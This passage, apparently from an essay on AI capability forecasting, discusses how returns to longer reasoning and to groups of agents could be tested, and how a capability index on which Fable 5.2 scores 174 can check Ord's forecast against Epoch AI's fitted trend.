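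The returns to longer reasoning are harder for outsiders to judge. A developer could settle much of the question by publishing a model's scores at 10 and 100 times the compute of its largest ordinary training tasks. If scores keep rising along the earlier curve, longer reasoning can drive progress without equally long training tasks. If they level off, developers have to pay for longer training tasks first. A useful test for groups of agents would compare one agent with many, using the same total tokens and giving the single agent as much time as it needs. A growing advantage for groups on hard tasks would support the optimists. If groups only finish sooner, they speed up research without extending what a model can do.

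The index can test Ord's forecast, but it will take most of 2027 to tell whether progress has slowed. Fable 5.2 already scores 174, a level that the trend fitted by Epoch AI would not reach until April 2027. The record could therefore stay unchanged for five months without falling below the trend.
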